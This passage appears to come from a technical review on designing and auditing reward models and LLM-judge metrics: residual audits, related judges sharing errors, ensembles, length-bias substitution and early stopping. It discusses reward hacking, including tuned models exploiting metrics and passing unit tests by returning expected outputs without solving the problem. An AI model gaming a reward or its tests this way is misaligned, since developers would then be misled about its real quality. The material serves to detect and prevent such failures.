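Having the judge solve each problem before seeing the answer it was grading worked just as well. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. If the judge's own answer does not depend on the one it is grading, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

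The method also prevented a false gain when used as a reward. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy did not improve.

Having the judge solve the problem first works less well on programming. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 solutions to each of 120 problems and selected the one that a judge rated highest. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, approval exceeded the true success rate by 38 points, or by 23 points if the judge solved the problem first. When the 1.7B model judged its own work, solving the problem first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of the solutions it produced as judge were wrong.

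A judge related to the generator may make the same mistakes and so confirm them, even if it answers first. The method also needs an answer that the judge can match exactly, so it does not apply directly to essays or advice.

### Separating relatedness from common weaknesses

The strongest evidence on relatedness comes from experiments that change how the models are related and little else. For example, *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, ranked the same 21 judges twice, first on test conversations written by GPT-5.5 and then on conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7. In the second ranking, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other judges' ranks barely changed.

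Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving the same students' answers to different judges. Liu and colleagues compared small judges that had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning with small judges that had not, which isolates the effect of inheritance, at least when gpt-oss-120b is the final grader. GPT-4.1's high scores could reflect either its relation to gpt-oss-120b or a weakness common to many judges.

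Zhou's results with Gemma are better evidence of a shared weakness, and so are the correlated errors that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found in models from different companies. Replacing a related judge with one from another company can remove a preference for familiar style but may not expose wrong answers that look right to most models.

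## Designing rewards and evaluations that can be checked

A developer who wants a metric unrelated to the reward first has to know where each scorer came from. The easiest safeguard is a written record of every reward and metric, listing its backbone, preference data, any teacher model that supplied labels, and the company or model family behind it. The table shows part of such a record for a developer who tunes an image generator on HPSv3 and is choosing a metric.

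| Candidate metric | Backbone | Source of judgments | Known overlap with HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | HPSv3's training mixture | Same human choices |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Pick-a-Pic | Pick-a-Pic supplied 350,000 of HPSv3's pairs |
| Checklist of the prompt's requirements | Qwen3.5-27B | Questions by Gemini-3-Pro | HPSv3's backbone is also a Qwen model |
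| Aesthetic score | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ratings of single images | None |

Developers should also record what they used each score for. If they used a metric to choose the training data or the final checkpoint, that metric has acted as a second reward.

The record is quick to fill in for open models, but companies often do not publish the necessary details for commercial ones. Kim and colleagues found two commercial models that made nearly identical mistakes but had no publicly known connection, so an empty overlap column does not prove that models are independent.

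### Keeping one evaluator outside

At least one evaluator should have no known overlap with the rewards and play no part in training or selection. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. Researchers can then calculate one set of residuals from each reference. If the references' errors are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets reflects only the judges' errors.

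An evaluator that is independent of the reward must also detect the changes that matter. The aesthetic score has no known overlap with HPSv3, but it ignores the prompt. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, and others made a claim broader or more certain. Human annotators confirmed which edits should change the verdict. The judges' thresholds were set so that at least 90% of verdicts would stay the same when only the wording changed. At those thresholds, 94.5% stayed the same, but only 31.9% of verdicts changed when they should have.

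A developer could test an image metric the same way, by taking a few hundred good images, garbling the text or adding a finger to a hand in each one, and counting how often the score falls. Agreement with published human labels is a weaker check. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a common test set for judges.

### Testing a judge on each new system

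Causal Judge Evaluation, a method from Landesberg and Narayan, combines a cheap judge's scores with a small number of expensive human ratings. The developer first fits a function f that converts the judge's score S into the expected human rating Y. In the simplest version, f cannot decrease as S rises. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a version that drops this restriction and can also account for an answer's length, since judges often favor long answers.

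For each new system, people then rate a random sample of its outputs. Each output's residual is its human rating minus its converted score, and the average residual is the judge's bias on that system with the sign reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[f(S)]=\mathbb{E}[Y-f(S)]$$

A negative average means the converted scores are too high. The developer tests whether the average differs from zero. If it does, the developer either refits the function for that system or stops reporting the system's converted scores as a measure of its quality.

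Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. Three others were a rerun with a new random seed, a version with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fifth gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the ratings.

When the raw judge scores were used as ratings, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Converting the scores and allowing for uncertainty in the conversion raised coverage to about 95%. The conversion fitted on the base system passed the residual test on the three ordinary systems but failed on the unhelpful one, where the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

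The method was also cheap. Judge scores for all the answers plus 250 GPT-5 ratings cost about $4, compared with about $55 for GPT-5 ratings of every answer. At the lower budget, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. Its average accuracy was 94% across all the sample sizes and budgets Landesberg and Narayan tried. They report that checking each new system adds 10–20% to the cost.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. The experiment used GPT-5 in place of people, and GPT-5 may share mistakes with GPT-4.1 nano. Nobody had tuned the systems against the judge, and a deliberately unhelpful system is easy to detect. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the problem of related models, GPT-4o-mini judged its own computer programs, and unit tests showed which ones worked. The average residual was −0.065, and an audit has to be large enough to detect a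 bias of about that size.

### How many outputs to rate

Suppose a developer scores 5,000 answers each from a base and a tuned chatbot. After conversion, the averages are 0.70 and 0.74, an apparent gain of 0.04. People then rate 200 random answers from the tuned model. The residuals average −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.018$$

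The 95% interval runs from about −0.095 to −0.025, which excludes zero. Adding the average residual to the tuned model's score gives 0.74 − 0.06 = 0.68, so the apparent gain becomes a loss of 0.02.

The conversion has its own error. If the developer fitted it on 200 base answers with similar residuals, the standard error of the corrected change is about 0.025, and its interval runs from −0.07 to +0.03. The audit therefore removes the evidence of a gain without showing that tuning did harm.

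The next table shows what larger and smaller audits can detect with the same spread of residuals, ignoring error in the conversion.

| Rated outputs | Standard error | 95% margin | Bias detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.035 | ±0.069 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.018 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |
| 800 | 0.009 | ±0.017 | 0.025 |
| 3,200 | 0.004 | ±0.009 | 0.012 |

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 ratings per system, which is enough to catch a large failure but not to confirm a gain of one or two points out of 100. A developer should therefore report the interval as well as whether the test passed. At $1 per rating, 200 ratings would cost $200 per system, compared with $5,000 for rating every answer.

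The judge remains useful after the audit because it reduces the number of human ratings needed. If its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.71, as in the Gaussian model, they explain half the variance in those ratings. Combining 200 human ratings with thousands of judge scores then gives an estimate about as precise as one from 400 human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the same combination is equivalent to about 267 human ratings.

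The residual test measures bias in the converted score, whatever its cause. In the Gaussian model, the average residual equals the quality gap at equal scores, so the unrelated metric again does worse than the closely related one. Adding the average residual gives the right answer for both, so developers should make this correction even for a metric they believe is independent.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately in ten bands of the judge's score. The top band matters most after tuning because the conversion is least certain there. Developers can have people rate extra outputs from that band, as long as the overall average gives those outputs less weight.

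Each audit also needs fresh ratings. If a developer audits ten checkpoints and picks the best, part of that checkpoint's lead is probably luck, and only a new sample of ratings can show how much.

### Auditing changes that have already passed

A team that makes many small changes may release those with large metric gains without measuring the outcome, for example when a gain exceeds the surrogate threshold effect. Schultzberg proves that the data the team does have are then consistent with any failure rate, from 0 to 100%, among the changes released this way.

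In Schultzberg's simulation, a team considered 150 changes per period and released about 19 of them on the metric alone. From the seventh period, once metric gains passed a certain point, larger gains came with worse outcomes, as might happen if changes had begun to exploit the metric. About 31% of the released changes then brought no benefit, compared with a promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the A/B tests on changes with middling scores detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

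When the team instead audited a random 40% of the changes it would have released by running A/B tests on them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. The audits required about eight extra tests per period. Harmful releases after the problem began fell from 59 to 23 per run, because the team went back to testing every change once the audits revealed the problem. When the team only refitted the release rule with the audit data, there were 31 harmful releases per run.

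A company that tunes only a few models a year should have people rate outputs from every one, since auditing 40% would leave most unchecked. Random audits suit frequent changes, such as new system prompts. These audits, like confirmatory trials in medicine, help only if they measure the outcome itself rather than the same surrogate again.

### When ensembles help

Developers can also try to make the reward harder to exploit, for instance by averaging several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking if the models are unbiased and make independent errors. It also warns that developers often fine-tune all the reward models from one base model, so the models share mistakes that averaging cannot remove.

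To see the effect, split each member's error into a part c that all J members share and an independent part u. Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement here is the members' average squared distance from their mean score. Consider two panels of four, in which every member's error has a variance of 1:

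| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Variance of average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar members | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Different members | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The panel that disagrees more has much less error. Close agreement among reward models is therefore no reason to trust their average.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that cut costs by attaching several output layers to one backbone. This can make the overlap worse because every member inherits that backbone's errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier evidence that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward training begins.

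Even ensemble members from different model families can fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen generator on the average approval of four language models from different developers, one of which was the generator itself. Averaging smoothed the reward curve, but training still collapsed late, as it had with a single evaluator. The translation ensemble that helped included word-overlap metrics, while the sum of four learned image rewards and the panels of LLM judges did little to remove shared errors. A new member is therefore most useful if it scores outputs differently from the rest.

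### Correcting a known bias

If a reward model favors long answers, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, but the generator may then exploit another feature instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem bias substitution.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on a reward model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments), and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not fall. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz in which the model writes its own answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The size of the fall in TriviaQA accuracy is uncertain because there were only four runs per setting. The researchers suggest that shorter answers leave less room for expressing doubt and that reward models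 tend to treat confidence as a sign of quality, but they did not test this explanation directly.

A bias can also seem to disappear because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across a pooled set of answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. On math problems, the same four favored longer answers more than before. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlations affect it.

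A second correction, based on long and short answers to the same prompt, reduced the within-prompt correlation in all five models and improved the selected answers for four of them. Corrections can therefore work, but evaluators cannot identify the effective ones from a pooled correlation.

The effect of a correction depends on the base model too. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of a points per unit of length. In the Gaussian model with ideal KL-penalized training, removing that bonus changes the average of any other feature φ by

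$$-\frac{a}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\varphi)$$

where the covariance is among the base model's outputs. With a = β = 1, accuracy falls by 0.3 if its covariance with length is 0.3, and rises by 0.3 if the covariance is −0.3. A benchmark of other models' answers does not contain this covariance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that one correction can have identical benchmark results and still succeed with one base model and do harm with another, even if the benchmark records every answer's true quality.

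They recommend trying a corrected reward on at least two base models, using best-of-n selection or a short training run. Developers should then measure correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

### Stopping early

If quality first rises and then falls, stopping at the peak avoids the damage. The difficulty is finding the peak with a metric that shares errors with the reward. In the formula from Gao and colleagues, the true gain is d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose the reward rises by αd, so that βd² of its rise is error, and the metric shares half of that error. The metric then rises by

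$$d\left(\alpha-\frac{\beta d}{2}\right)$$

which peaks at d = α/β. At that distance the true gain is zero, so a developer who waited for the metric to peak would have lost the whole benefit.

Having people rate 200 outputs from each of five checkpoints would take 1,000 ratings and might show a clear peak in those ratings. Stopping training at that peak limits over-optimization, but a metric related to the reward will still exaggerate the gain.

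### Checks without a learned scorer

Checks based on unit tests, exact answers to math problems or word limits use no learned scorer, so they cannot share the errors of the reward's backbone. They take little compute to run on every output, but each measures only part of a model's performance. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the fall in accuracy on TriviaQA. Checks that compare an output with a reference can also penalize good alternatives, as chrF does with translations that use different words.

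These checks can lose their independence if developers also use them as rewards. A model trained to pass a fixed set of unit tests could learn to return the expected outputs without solving the problem. Developers should keep some tests out of training and write new ones when the task changes.

### When the reward is good enough as a metric

Reporting the reward itself can be reasonable because training already computes it and its scale stays the same throughout a project. The reward may also be the most accurate scorer available, in which case an unrelated metric would add noise. If tuning acts only through the reward, the reward also satisfies Prentice's criterion.

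The reward is enough to check whether optimization is working. If the reward does not rise on new prompts, the training code may have a bug or the generator may have memorized its training prompts. The reward can also help a developer compare learning rates in short runs with the same base model and reward, and drop failed runs before paying for ratings.

A metric that shares a learned model with the reward is not enough to establish how much quality improved or to decide when to stop tuning. It also can't fairly compare different rewards or sources of training data, because it favors the option most similar to itself, as the CLAP metric probably did with CLAP-ranked data. A team might still release a small change based on the reward alone if it can undo the change quickly and monitors the effects on users. Before releasing a newly tuned model, the team should have people rate that model's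 own outputs.
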